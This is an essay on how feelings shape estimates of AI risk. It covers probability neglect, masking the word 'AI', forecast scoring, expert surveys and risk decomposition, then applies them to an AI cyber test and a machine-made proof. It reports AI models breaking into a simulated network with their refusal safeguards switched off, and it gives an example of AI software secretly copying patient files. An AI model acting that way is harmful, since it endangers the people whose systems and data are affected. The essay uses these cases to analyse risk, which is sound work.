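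Official warnings are often more precise than a worry but less precise than a number. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. On British intelligence analysts' published scale, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, spoke in November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. "Real prospect" isn't on the scale, and nobody can say how many incidents would be unprecedented. The headline of *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) is more useful because it predicts that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which can be tested once someone decides which attacks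 count as AI-powered.

A percentage can express a feeling. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that many people who answer "50%" mean only that they have no idea. A frightened person may say 50% and a calm person 1% without either thinking any harder than they would to tick "high" or "low".

### Whether the answer moves when the odds do

One way to check whether feeling is driving a judgment of risk is to change the odds and see whether the judgment changes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this insensitivity to the odds *probability neglect*. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is.

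The best-known evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked students how much they would pay to avoid either a small or a large chance of something unpleasant. The table shows the median answers.

| What the student would avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A short, painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

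The students paid roughly what the odds warranted to avoid losing money. But when the chance of a shock was 99 times as high, they paid less than one and a half times as much to avoid it.

In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues found something similar in 153 psychology students in Belgium. Each student first said how much extra they would pay for a medicine without a particular side effect, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then made 30 choices between pairs of medicines and 30 matched choices between losses of money. If a student had priced insomnia at €40, a 10% chance of insomnia in one task became a 10% chance of losing €40 in the other.

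When the choice was about money, between 81% and 89% of the students chose as if they were multiplying each loss by its probability. When it was about side effects, about 61% chose as if they picked the one that would upset them less, regardless of its probability. Philips and colleagues told about half of the students to answer as fast as possible, and the share who ignored probability was the same in both groups. Asking assessors to take their time is therefore unlikely to prevent probability neglect, although even the students who weren't rushed took only about five seconds per choice.

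Multiplying €40 by 10% is easier than multiplying insomnia by 10%, so part of the difference may come from the arithmetic. Philips and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point to earlier work in which the difference persisted when people saw each side effect listed with its price.

An assessor can run a version of this check on the hospital's board. Half of the members say how much the hospital should spend to remove a 1-in-100 yearly chance that the translation program kills a patient. The other half answer the same question for a 1-in-10,000 chance. If the first group says €50,000 on average and the second says €40,000, the members are mostly responding to the thought of a patient dying, more than to its probability. Each half sees only its own question, because anyone who saw both would notice the factor of 100 and adjust the answer to look sensible.

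The number of victims needs the same check. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were similar, at $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A third check compares estimates for different dates. The chance of a death by 2030 can't be smaller than the chance of one by 2027, so an assessor who gives a lower figure for 2030 has not been thinking about the dates.

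An estimate can pass these checks and still be wrong, since a person can be consistently ten times too high. It can also be rational to fail them. A hospital might spend almost as much on the smaller risk as on the larger one because it wants patients to see that it takes their safety seriously. In that case, the board should list gaining patients' trust as a separate reason for the spending.

### Moods that have nothing to do with AI

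The feelings that affect a risk estimate may come from something unrelated to the risk, such as a bad night's sleep. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore (1983) telephoned students on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The students were less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Once they could blame the weather for their gloom, they apparently stopped treating it as information about their lives. By this logic, assessors should write down whatever else is affecting their mood before they estimate a risk.

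Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect this procedure is supposed to correct. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) compared the daily weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans and found no reliable connection. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine studies of whether mood changes judgments of well-being and found small effects, most of them not statistically significant.

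The influence of particular emotions is better supported. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001) that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk while angry people made optimistic ones. Lerner and colleagues repeated the comparison with 973 Americans in the weeks after the September 11 attacks. People prompted to feel angry gave lower estimates of the danger from terrorism than people prompted to feel afraid.

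Asking assessors only whether they feel good or bad would miss this, because fear and anger both feel bad but push estimates in opposite directions. The translator is angry with the doctors, and her anger may be making her less alarmed about the program.

Writing down one's mood when making an estimate is worth doing, since it takes a minute and does little harm. But no one should adjust the estimate because of it, since nobody knows how many percentage points a bad mood is worth, and people who try to correct for it may correct too much. It is safer to make the estimate again on another day, without looking at the first one, and average the two. Neither method corrects for dread of AI itself, which persists from one day to the next.

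### Hiding the words that alarm people

Label-swap experiments measure how much the word "AI" changes people's judgments. To avoid this effect, one person can rewrite each piece of evidence without "AI", "humanlike" or any verb that suggests a mind. A second person, who hasn't seen the original, then judges from the rewritten version how likely the named harm is.

The sentence "A humanlike AI agent secretly decided to copy patient files" might become "Software copied 300 patient files to a server outside the hospital and made no entry in the log." A specialist in hospital security can rate the second version about as well as any other report of lost data. The words "secretly decided" add an intention that perhaps nobody observed.

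Forensic science offers some evidence that hiding irrelevant information helps experts. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years earlier. The researchers told them that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Four of the five no longer called them a match. Five people is a very small sample, but those four were contradicting their own judgments about the same prints.

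Masking fails when it removes facts relevant to the risk, such as that the same system runs in 400 other hospitals or that it acts faster than anyone can intervene. The rewritten version should state such facts plainly. Raters may also guess what the software is from its tasks, since few other programs write condolence letters.

A sensible compromise is to have people rate the masked version first, then show them the original and let them revise their rating if they give a written reason. "It runs in 400 hospitals" is a good reason, but a rater who writes "It's AI" also needs to explain why that changes the risk.

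### Commitments and scores

People can also explain away evidence, so an assessor should decide before it arrives what would change the estimate and by how much. AI companies do a version of this for their own models. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

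A threshold like this makes it harder to choose what a result means after seeing that it is frightening or profitable. People can still argue about what counts as "well-defended". The threshold also concerns what a model can do, so crossing it doesn't show how many attacks to expect.

Once the date in a forecast has passed, the assessor can score the forecast, usually with the Brier score. This is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

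In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists how likely it was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% on average and the specialists 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025, which gives these scores:

(1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters

(1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 for the specialists

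Both are dreadful, and one question can't establish who forecasts better. Forecasters who did better on the questions the institute could score by 2025 did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The main weakness of scoring is that it measures skill at predicting the next few years, which may not carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Asking 272 experts three times

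When there is no record to check an estimate against, assessors often combine many people's judgments. One way to do this is the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Because their answers are anonymous, experts don't have to agree with a famous colleague or appear unafraid to a sceptical one. The written reasons let them respond to each other's arguments as well as to the average.

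Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, industry, government and civil society. Of these, 214 completed every round. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts did this first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they are, and then assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

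| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

In all, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly that chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be

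1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they didn't ask about the combined risk and the catastrophes are probably correlated. They are right about the correlation, but an expert who believes the separate figures should be able to give a combined one, and asking for it would be a useful check.

The meaning of "catastrophic" accounts for some of the high figures. It includes a loss of $100 billion spread over five years and the whole world, which is much easier to imagine than a million deaths, so the 21% should not be read as the chance of mass death. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

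The answer format may have raised the figures too. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that people who divide probability among several categories tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little. With five levels of harm, an equal share is 20%. This bias would help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5% even with practical efforts to reduce them. An assessor could test for the effect by giving some experts only two levels, "catastrophic" and "anything less", and others five. If the format doesn't matter, both groups should give catastrophe the same probability.

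The published figures are averages, which a few extreme answers can pull upwards. If nine experts say 5% and the tenth says 90%, the average is 13.5%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are, so the spread of answers is more informative than the average.

A Delphi study also does little to correct for a feeling that the whole panel shares. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts, and may be especially worried about the risks in their own field, which are the ones they rated. Reading one another's reasons over three rounds could make them more accurate, but it could just as well lead them toward the same mistake.

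### Tracing the paths to harm

Engineers have another way to estimate the risk of disasters too rare to count. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and work out how likely each is. The method came to prominence in the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. If a reactor has two cooling pumps, each with a 1-in-100 chance of failing when needed, and no single cause can disable both, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000.

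Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why this arithmetic is hard to apply to AI. Engineers know how often a power grid's generators, lines and breakers fail, but a modern AI model has no such parts. Its behaviour can change whenever the developer retrains it, and it may fail in ways that nobody has included in the analysis. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a model to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

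Their version therefore starts with the system's abilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. Assessors identify the harms each of these could lead to, then trace the chain of causes from the system to the people it might hurt. For each chain, they choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as powers of ten, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind the choice.

For the hospital's translation program, an assessor might put the yearly chance of a death from a dropped "not" between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, assuming a pharmacist reads every sheet. Anyone can check that assumption by spending a night in the pharmacy. If nobody reads the sheets after ten o'clock, the assessor has to move the estimate to a higher band, however reassuring the program sounds.

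A person still has to choose the band, and someone who dreads the program can choose one that is too high, which makes the estimated risk ten times larger. At least others can see that choice. Assessors also can't trace a path they haven't thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving a generous margin for unforeseen failures, but feeling can also influence how large a margin assessors choose.

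### Six steps and the routes nobody listed

Breaking a risk into steps helps most when a vivid story has made it seem more likely than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The invasion made the story easier to believe, and the second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone.

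Stories about AI catastrophe have the same appeal, and multiplication is a good antidote. Suppose a disaster requires six things to happen in turn, and each has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, estimates the risk at about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, which range from 40% to 95%. Even if each of the six steps has a probability of 60%, the product is only about 5%, though someone who found every step likely might have guessed 70% for the whole.

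Breaking a risk into stages and multiplying their probabilities can make a real danger look negligible. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives less than 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination the following summer.

Estimates like Silver's often go wrong because the steps share a cause. A candidate who survives three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should no longer be 50%. To see how much this can matter, suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a careless world, each of six steps towards an AI disaster has a probability of 0.95. In a careful world, each has a probability of 0.25. Someone who considers the steps one at a time will correctly put each at 0.6, the average, and get 5% for all six.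 The correct answer is

½ × 0.95⁶ + ½ × 0.25⁶ = 37%

The estimate will also be too low if it leaves out routes to the harm. A patient can take a double dose because the program dropped a "not", but also because it changed a number or because someone printed another patient's sheet. If the three routes are independent and each has a 5% chance of causing a double dose, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. People are bad at noticing such omissions. Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with several major ones left out. Participants, including professional mechanics, assigned far too little of the omitted reasons' probability to "all other problems".

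The answer can also depend on which outcome the assessor breaks into steps. A worried assessor could list six safeguards that all have to work, give each a probability of 0.8, and conclude that the chance of safety is only 26%. A calm assessor could list six failures that all have to occur, give each the same probability, and conclude that the chance of disaster is 26%. Anyone who uses one list should also draw up the other and estimate the whole risk directly. If the three answers are far apart, the assessor has probably missed a route to one of the outcomes or a cause that several items share.

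### What the Zero Energy test changes

Test results published in December 2026 show how these procedures work on alarming news. The AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168.

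The institute had built earlier networks with a weak point for models to find, but it put none in this one. The result is also in line with a separate assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some reports contrasted the five hours of the fastest run with the five months that the institute had spent on the network. This contrast is more vivid than informative because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, it compares passing a test with building one. A masked version of the evidence might read: "A tool that costs $168 per attempt took over a well-secured simulated network in 12 of 12 attempts." A security specialist should still find that alarming, so the alarm doesn't depend on the word "AI".

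Several features of the test make real attacks look easier than they are. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No security staff were watching the network, so the test can't show whether a model would be detected. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold.

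But the network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a statement quoted by Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest that the model would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. But even another hundred runs on the same network wouldn't show how often the model would succeed on a different one.

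An assessor needs a named event to find out how the test changes an estimate of real attacks. Suppose the event is that, by the end of 2027, criminals using AI break into a British hospital's systems and force it to cancel operations. One route to that event has four steps. The probabilities for these steps are hypothetical, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Before the test | After the test |
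|---|---|---|
| A model can take over a well-secured network unaided | 40% | 95% |
| Criminals get such a model without working safeguards | 50% | 50% |
| They use it against a British hospital | 80% | 80% |
| It defeats the hospital's security staff, and the hospital cancels operations | 50% | 60% |
| All four | 8% | 23% |

The test provides evidence mainly about the first step. It provides little about the fourth, because there were no defenders, and none about the second, because the institute had removed the safeguards itself. Evidence about the safeguards has to come from other sources. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but a determined criminal can try repeatedly, and the safeguards don't apply to models from other developers.

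The estimate for this route has nearly tripled, but criminals don't need the best model to get into a badly protected hospital. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that make use of AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. None of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new, and many attackers relied on cheap open models. Suppose the assessor had already put the chance of the named event by this duller route at 25%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to the event is

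before the test: 1 − (0.92 × 0.75) = 31%

after the test: 1 − (0.77 × 0.75) = 42%

So the test raises the overall estimate by 11 percentage points, which is a lot for one piece of evidence but much less than the tripling suggests. If the NCSC's report led the assessor to raise the duller route from 25% to 35%, the total would go up by almost 8 points more, to 50%. A report about old weaknesses frightens people less than a machine that defeats every defence, but it can matter nearly as much. (The two routes probably share causes, such as a hospital's small security budget, so the true totals would be somewhat lower.)

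Evidence of actual attacks has appeared more slowly than evidence of ability. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued security fixes at record rates over the summer, but that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks by late September. Exploitation of newly found flaws had not risen comparably in early November either. An assessor who took the summer's warnings as proof of imminent disaster should have lowered the estimate a little in the autumn, then raised it again when the NCSC saw more attacks. The NCSC's response to the test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". These figures support that claim, but a hospital can't tell from it whether its risk has gone up by a tenth or tenfold.

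The test also made it possible to check a forecast. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that officials had not expected any model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, Geo News reports. The institute has repeatedly revised its forecasts of such abilities upwards this year, according to Thesis9. A good forecaster's revisions should go down about as often as up, because a forecaster who can predict an upward revision should make it now. The institute's record is therefore a reason, independent of dread, to expect the next model to do better than the current forecast.

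### A proof that hurts nobody

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof and a computer-checked version. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

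A mathematician who has spent twenty years on such problems may find this more upsetting than the news about Zero Energy, because it threatens their standing and perhaps their job. Most mathematicians have never defended a computer network, so the Zero Energy news doesn't threaten them in that way. But a theorem about waves doesn't put any patients in danger.

The proof is still evidence about AI's general capability. A model that can complete a long, original argument without a mistake is probably better at other long tasks, including harmful ones. But the proof is only weak evidence that an attack on a hospital is coming. Suppose that in October, before the Zero Energy results came out, an assessor put the chance of the hospital attack at 31%. She thinks there was a 30% chance of seeing a proof like this by now if the attack is coming and a 25% chance if it isn't. The proof is then 1.2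 times as likely if the attack is coming, so her estimate should rise to 35%.

After December the proof adds almost nothing to that estimate, because the institute has measured how good the models are at breaking into networks and the assessor no longer has to guess it from mathematics. The proof is, however, strong evidence that AI will soon do a large share of mathematical research, and fairly strong evidence that it can speed up the research that produces better AI.

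The same arithmetic can show when a reaction goes beyond the evidence. If a mathematician's estimate of the hospital attack jumped from 31% to 60% on the day of the announcement, he was treating the proof as more than three times as likely to appear if the attack is coming as it would be otherwise, and he should be able to say why. He understands better than most people how hard the problem was, which might justify some of the jump. If he can give no reason that connects the proof to hospitals, the rest may come from how it changed his view of himself.

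The same question applies to a colleague who had always said that no machine could prove such a theorem and who now says that the proof changes nothing. Masking the word "AI" wouldn't help with either of them, because it would leave only a theorem as evidence. It would have helped to ask both of them in September what they would conclude if a machine proved the conjecture.

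## Deciding how much weight the remaining dread deserves

After the audits, the masked ratings and the forecasts, the hospital translator might estimate a 5% chance that a dosing error will seriously injure a patient by the end of 2027, and still dread the program. Someone will tell her that she feels this way only because the doctors have stopped asking for her by name. If that is true, it explains her dread, but it doesn't show that the program is safe.

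### Explaining a belief and refuting it

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by a fire and picturing a snake biting its own tail. He was right about the structure, even though dozing is an unreliable way to discover one.

The way a belief formed can be a reason to doubt it. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives the example of a person who thinks sunlight is extremely dangerous and then learns that she has a virus that makes its hosts think so. She no longer has a reason for the belief, because the virus would have made her believe this even if sunlight were harmless. Philosophers use *debunking* to mean challenging a belief by pointing to the process that formed it, without offering evidence against it.

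So explaining what caused a belief weakens it only if that cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Even then, losing a reason for the belief doesn't give the person a reason to believe the opposite. The infected woman should go back to the other evidence, such as a dermatologist's figures on skin cancer, rather than conclude that sunlight is safe.

Someone might tell the translator, "You fear AI because it threatens your status." The doctors go to the program first because it is fast and usually right, and they would do so even more readily if it never made a dangerous mistake. Her pride would suffer whether or not the program made such mistakes, so any fear of overdoses that comes from hurt pride is no evidence about overdoses. The dropped "not" is still evidence of danger, because a nurse found the error on the sheet.

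The same hurt is better evidence of a different harm, the loss of bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose power when nobody needs them any more. The translator feels slighted because the doctors need her less, and she would probably feel less slighted if they still needed her. Her feeling is therefore some evidence of that loss, though a count of how often the doctors call her would be better evidence.

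The argument "You dismiss the danger because it threatens your work" fails in the same way. Her colleague would insist that no machine can translate, regardless of whether the program was safe or lethal, so his calm is evidence of neither safety nor danger. An assessor who sets aside both the translator's fear and the colleague's calm is left with the 5% that the other evidence supports, not 50%.

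Both accusations are also factual claims, and the people who make them rarely check them. Anyone who says that status threat caused a person's fear has to show that the person feels that threat and would be less afraid without it. Researchers struggle to show this for groups of hundreds, so a guess about one translator deserves little confidence.

### What a feeling might pick up

Slovic thinks that feelings carry information and that the public's idea of risk is in some ways richer than the experts'. In *Perception of Risk*, he describes accidents as signals. A train wreck that kills many people may disturb few people beyond the victims' families, because everyone understands trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country, because people take it as a sign of worse to come.

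Being more alarmed by a program's error than by a person's can be good reasoning, because the program's error can be stronger evidence of unreliability. Suppose a new translation program is equally likely to be good, making 1 serious error in 10,000 sheets, or poor, making 10. If exactly one serious error turns up in the first 100 sheets, the chance that the program is poor rises from 50% to about 90%. The same error by a translator with a twenty-year record would hardly change anyone's opinion of her.

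The philosopher Sabine Roeser, of Delft University of Technology, argues that indignation and sympathy help people notice morally important features of a risk that a death count leaves out, such as whether those who bear it agreed to it and whether somebody else gets the benefit. When welfare claimants are angry that an office screened them for fraud without telling them, their anger is about a real wrong. Roeser thinks emotions can be mistaken, so she wants people to discuss and correct them. She objects both to officials who ignore public feeling and to those who simply obey it.

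Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, went further in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He conceded that "revulsion is not an argument", but held that in crucial cases, such as incest, it expresses a deep wisdom that people can't fully explain by reasoning. Someone who finds machine-written condolence letters creepy could appeal to the same idea.

Martha Nussbaum replied in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that people have felt the same revulsion, with the same certainty, towards Jews, women, gay men and members of lower castes. She thinks disgust is mostly about contamination, whereas indignation is about a wrong or a harm, which other people can examine. By her standard, "nobody asked the patients" deserves consideration because someone can check whether it is true, but "it's just wrong for a machine to do that" gives an outsider nothing to examine. Kass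 could answer that he is talking about wisdom that people can't articulate. But he also admits that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, and he offers no reliable way to tell those cases from the ones in which revulsion reflects wisdom, so an assessor can't give weight to a feeling on that basis.

Sunstein trusts public fear much less than Slovic does. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) starts from a comparison the US Environmental Protection Agency made in the late 1980s. The public's greatest health worries included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, which the agency's experts did not rank at all. The public worried least about indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, but the experts ranked both high. The agency's spending seemed to follow the public's worries.

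Slovic argues that people care about qualities such as dread and control as well as the number of deaths. Sunstein suspects that people are often just wrong about the number of deaths. Someone who wrongly believed that pesticides kill thousands might rate them badly on dread and control for that reason. In one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, smoking came 9th and marijuana 85th, although people choose both. Sunstein also doubts that "dread" explains anything, because calling a risk dreadful may just mean that it seems large.

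People may also see a danger and overlook the drawbacks of removing it. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, even though experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed the schools for weeks, the parents turned against it.

Sunstein tends to treat the experts' ranking as the truth, but Rowe and Wright's review found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately than lay people in general. On radon, though, the experts had good grounds for their ranking because they could use records of lung cancer among miners.

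Sunstein concludes that policy should respond "to people's values, not to their errors". He accepts that some deaths are worse than others and that dangers people can't easily avoid deserve extra attention, so he and Roeser agree on more than their tone suggests. The environmental agency tried to quantify such values when it was considering limits on arsenic. In one version of its calculation, it raised the money value of the risk by 7% because people had not chosen the exposure and could not control it, but it did not change the probability of cancer.

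### How far dread should move an estimate

If dread is a signal at all, its strength depends on how much more often it accompanies real hazards than harmless things. Suppose that 5% of new technologies are seriously harmful, and that people dread 80% of the harmful ones and 40% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 50 are harmful, and people dread 40 of those. They also dread 380 of the 950 harmless ones. The chance that a dreaded technology is harmful is therefore

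40 / (40 + 380) = 9.5%

The dread has almost doubled the estimate, but more than nine dreaded technologies in ten are still harmless.

Now suppose that people are more easily frightened and dread 75% of the harmless technologies. Then 712.5 harmless ones on average join the 40 harmful ones:

40 / (40 + 712.5) = 5.3%

In this case dread is nearly worthless as evidence, even though it still accompanies 80% of the real hazards. A person who defends their fear by listing disasters that people rightly feared is talking only about that 80%. The share of harmless things that people dread matters as much, and it includes all the things that people feared for no reason and have since forgotten.

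An assessor who treats public dread of one AI system as evidence of danger also has to treat a lack of dread about another as evidence of safety. With the first set of figures, people feel no dread about 10 of the harmful technologies and 570 of the harmless ones, so the chance that an undreaded technology is harmful falls to 1.7%. With the second set, it falls only to 4%.

These calculations assume that the dread adds new information. Suppose an assessor has read about the Zero Energy test, in which AI models took over a simulated company network, and has raised their estimate of the chance of a damaging attack on a hospital from 31% to 42%. The assessor then notices a feeling of dread. The dread should not raise the estimate further, because the test result caused it and would have caused it whether or not an attack was coming. If the assessor treated the dread as separate evidence, twice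 as likely when a hazard is real, they would count the test result twice and raise the estimate to 59%.

Crowds make this mistake worse. If ten neighbours' fears were independent signals, each twice as likely when a hazard is real as when it isn't, together they would raise the estimated probability of a real hazard from 5% to 98%. If all ten neighbours are frightened because they read the same headline, their fear adds no evidence beyond that headline. Talking to one another can frighten them further without any new evidence. Sunstein cites a finding that people grow more concerned when they discuss a very unlikely risk, even if most of what they hear is credible reassurance.

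Dread can still add information when it comes from experience that nobody has written down. A night nurse who has seen forty small oddities in the program's sheets may feel uneasy without being able to list them. Her unease deserves more weight than the unease of a visitor who has only heard the program's voice on the telephone. If she starts keeping a list, the assessor should use that instead of her unease.

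### Dread's record

Nobody knows whether the right figure for harmless technologies is 40% or 75%, because nobody has compiled a proper record of what people dreaded and what happened next. Arguments about dread mostly rely on famous cases.

The best-known case against giving weight to dread comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he argued that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 2001, and that some died in crashes as a result. He estimated that there were 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of that year, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

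Other researchers got very different results. Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, analysed the same data more systematically and found no significant national increase in miles driven or deaths. They did find more deaths in the Northeast, and more fatal accidents there in which police had cited someone for alcohol or drugs, and suggested that stress near the attacks had made people drive worse. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, allowed for weather, road conditions and existing trends and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's rate. They thought the total might be as high as 2,300. The estimate depends heavily on how many deaths one would have expected without the attacks.

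*An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a reply to Gigerenzer, points out that national figures, however accurate, don't show who died. Researchers would have to examine individual crashes to learn whether the victims would otherwise have flown. New security checks had also made flying slower, so some people could have driven to save time rather than out of fear. In Spain, people avoided trains after the Madrid bombings of 2004, but Alejandro López-Rousseau found no matching rise in driving or road deaths. Dread seems to cause extra deaths in this way only where the alternative is both dangerous and easy to choose.

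The attacks probably led to additional road deaths, but it is much less certain that fear of flying caused most of them. Even if Gigerenzer is right, the case is about what people did because of their dread. In October 2001, Americans had good reason to think a hijacking was more likely than they had thought in August. If they made a mistake, it was failing to compare the risk of flying with the risk of driving. A patient can make the same mistake by refusing the program's translation and taking home an English sheet she can't read.

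Alarm was a better guide in early 2020. An article in The New York Times said that emotions can bias people's decisions and that fear of the new coronavirus was rampant, although only 12 people in the United States had confirmed infections. In a column for Bloomberg, Sunstein (2020) compared the low risk of infection in a city with familiar risks such as flu, and warned of the "potentially devastating consequences of probability neglect". Confirmed American cases passed 100,000 before the end of March, and more than 300,000 Americans died of the disease that year.

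For someone in a city with hardly any infections, the risk that week may well have been as low as Sunstein thought. But 12 cases become almost 100,000 after thirteen doublings, so a person who feared what the 12 might turn into was not neglecting probability. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* (2020) argues that Sunstein had no good grounds for applying the idea to the pandemic, and turns attention to the people who played the threat down. Sunstein had changed course by March 26, when he published the column *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful*.

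Some of the alarm was misplaced. The New York Times article also described a growing suspicion that any Asian person might carry the virus. The public's fear was also little new evidence for epidemiologists, because most of it came from the same reports out of China that they were reading.

Dread looks deadly if the example is September 11 and wise if it is the coronavirus. People choose such examples knowing how things turned out, and that knowledge also distorts their sense of what anyone could have foreseen. Fischhoff showed this in 1975 with accounts of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Readers who were told that a particular side had won thought that outcome had been more predictable than other readers did.

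An alarm is especially hard to evaluate if people acted on it and little harm followed. In the late 1990s, programmers spent years correcting software that would have misread the year 2000. Little went wrong when the date arrived, and people still disagree about whether the danger was exaggerated or the repairs worked.

A fair record would start with a list of technologies, including dull ones, drawn up before the outcomes were known. It would also need dread ratings from that time, a fixed definition of serious harm, and judges who decide what happened without seeing the ratings. The Oregon survey of 1978 could be a start, but it covered only 30 activities, and people already knew many of their dangers. Until a better record exists, an assessor should treat figures like 80% and 40% as guesses, try several values, and see whether the decision changes.

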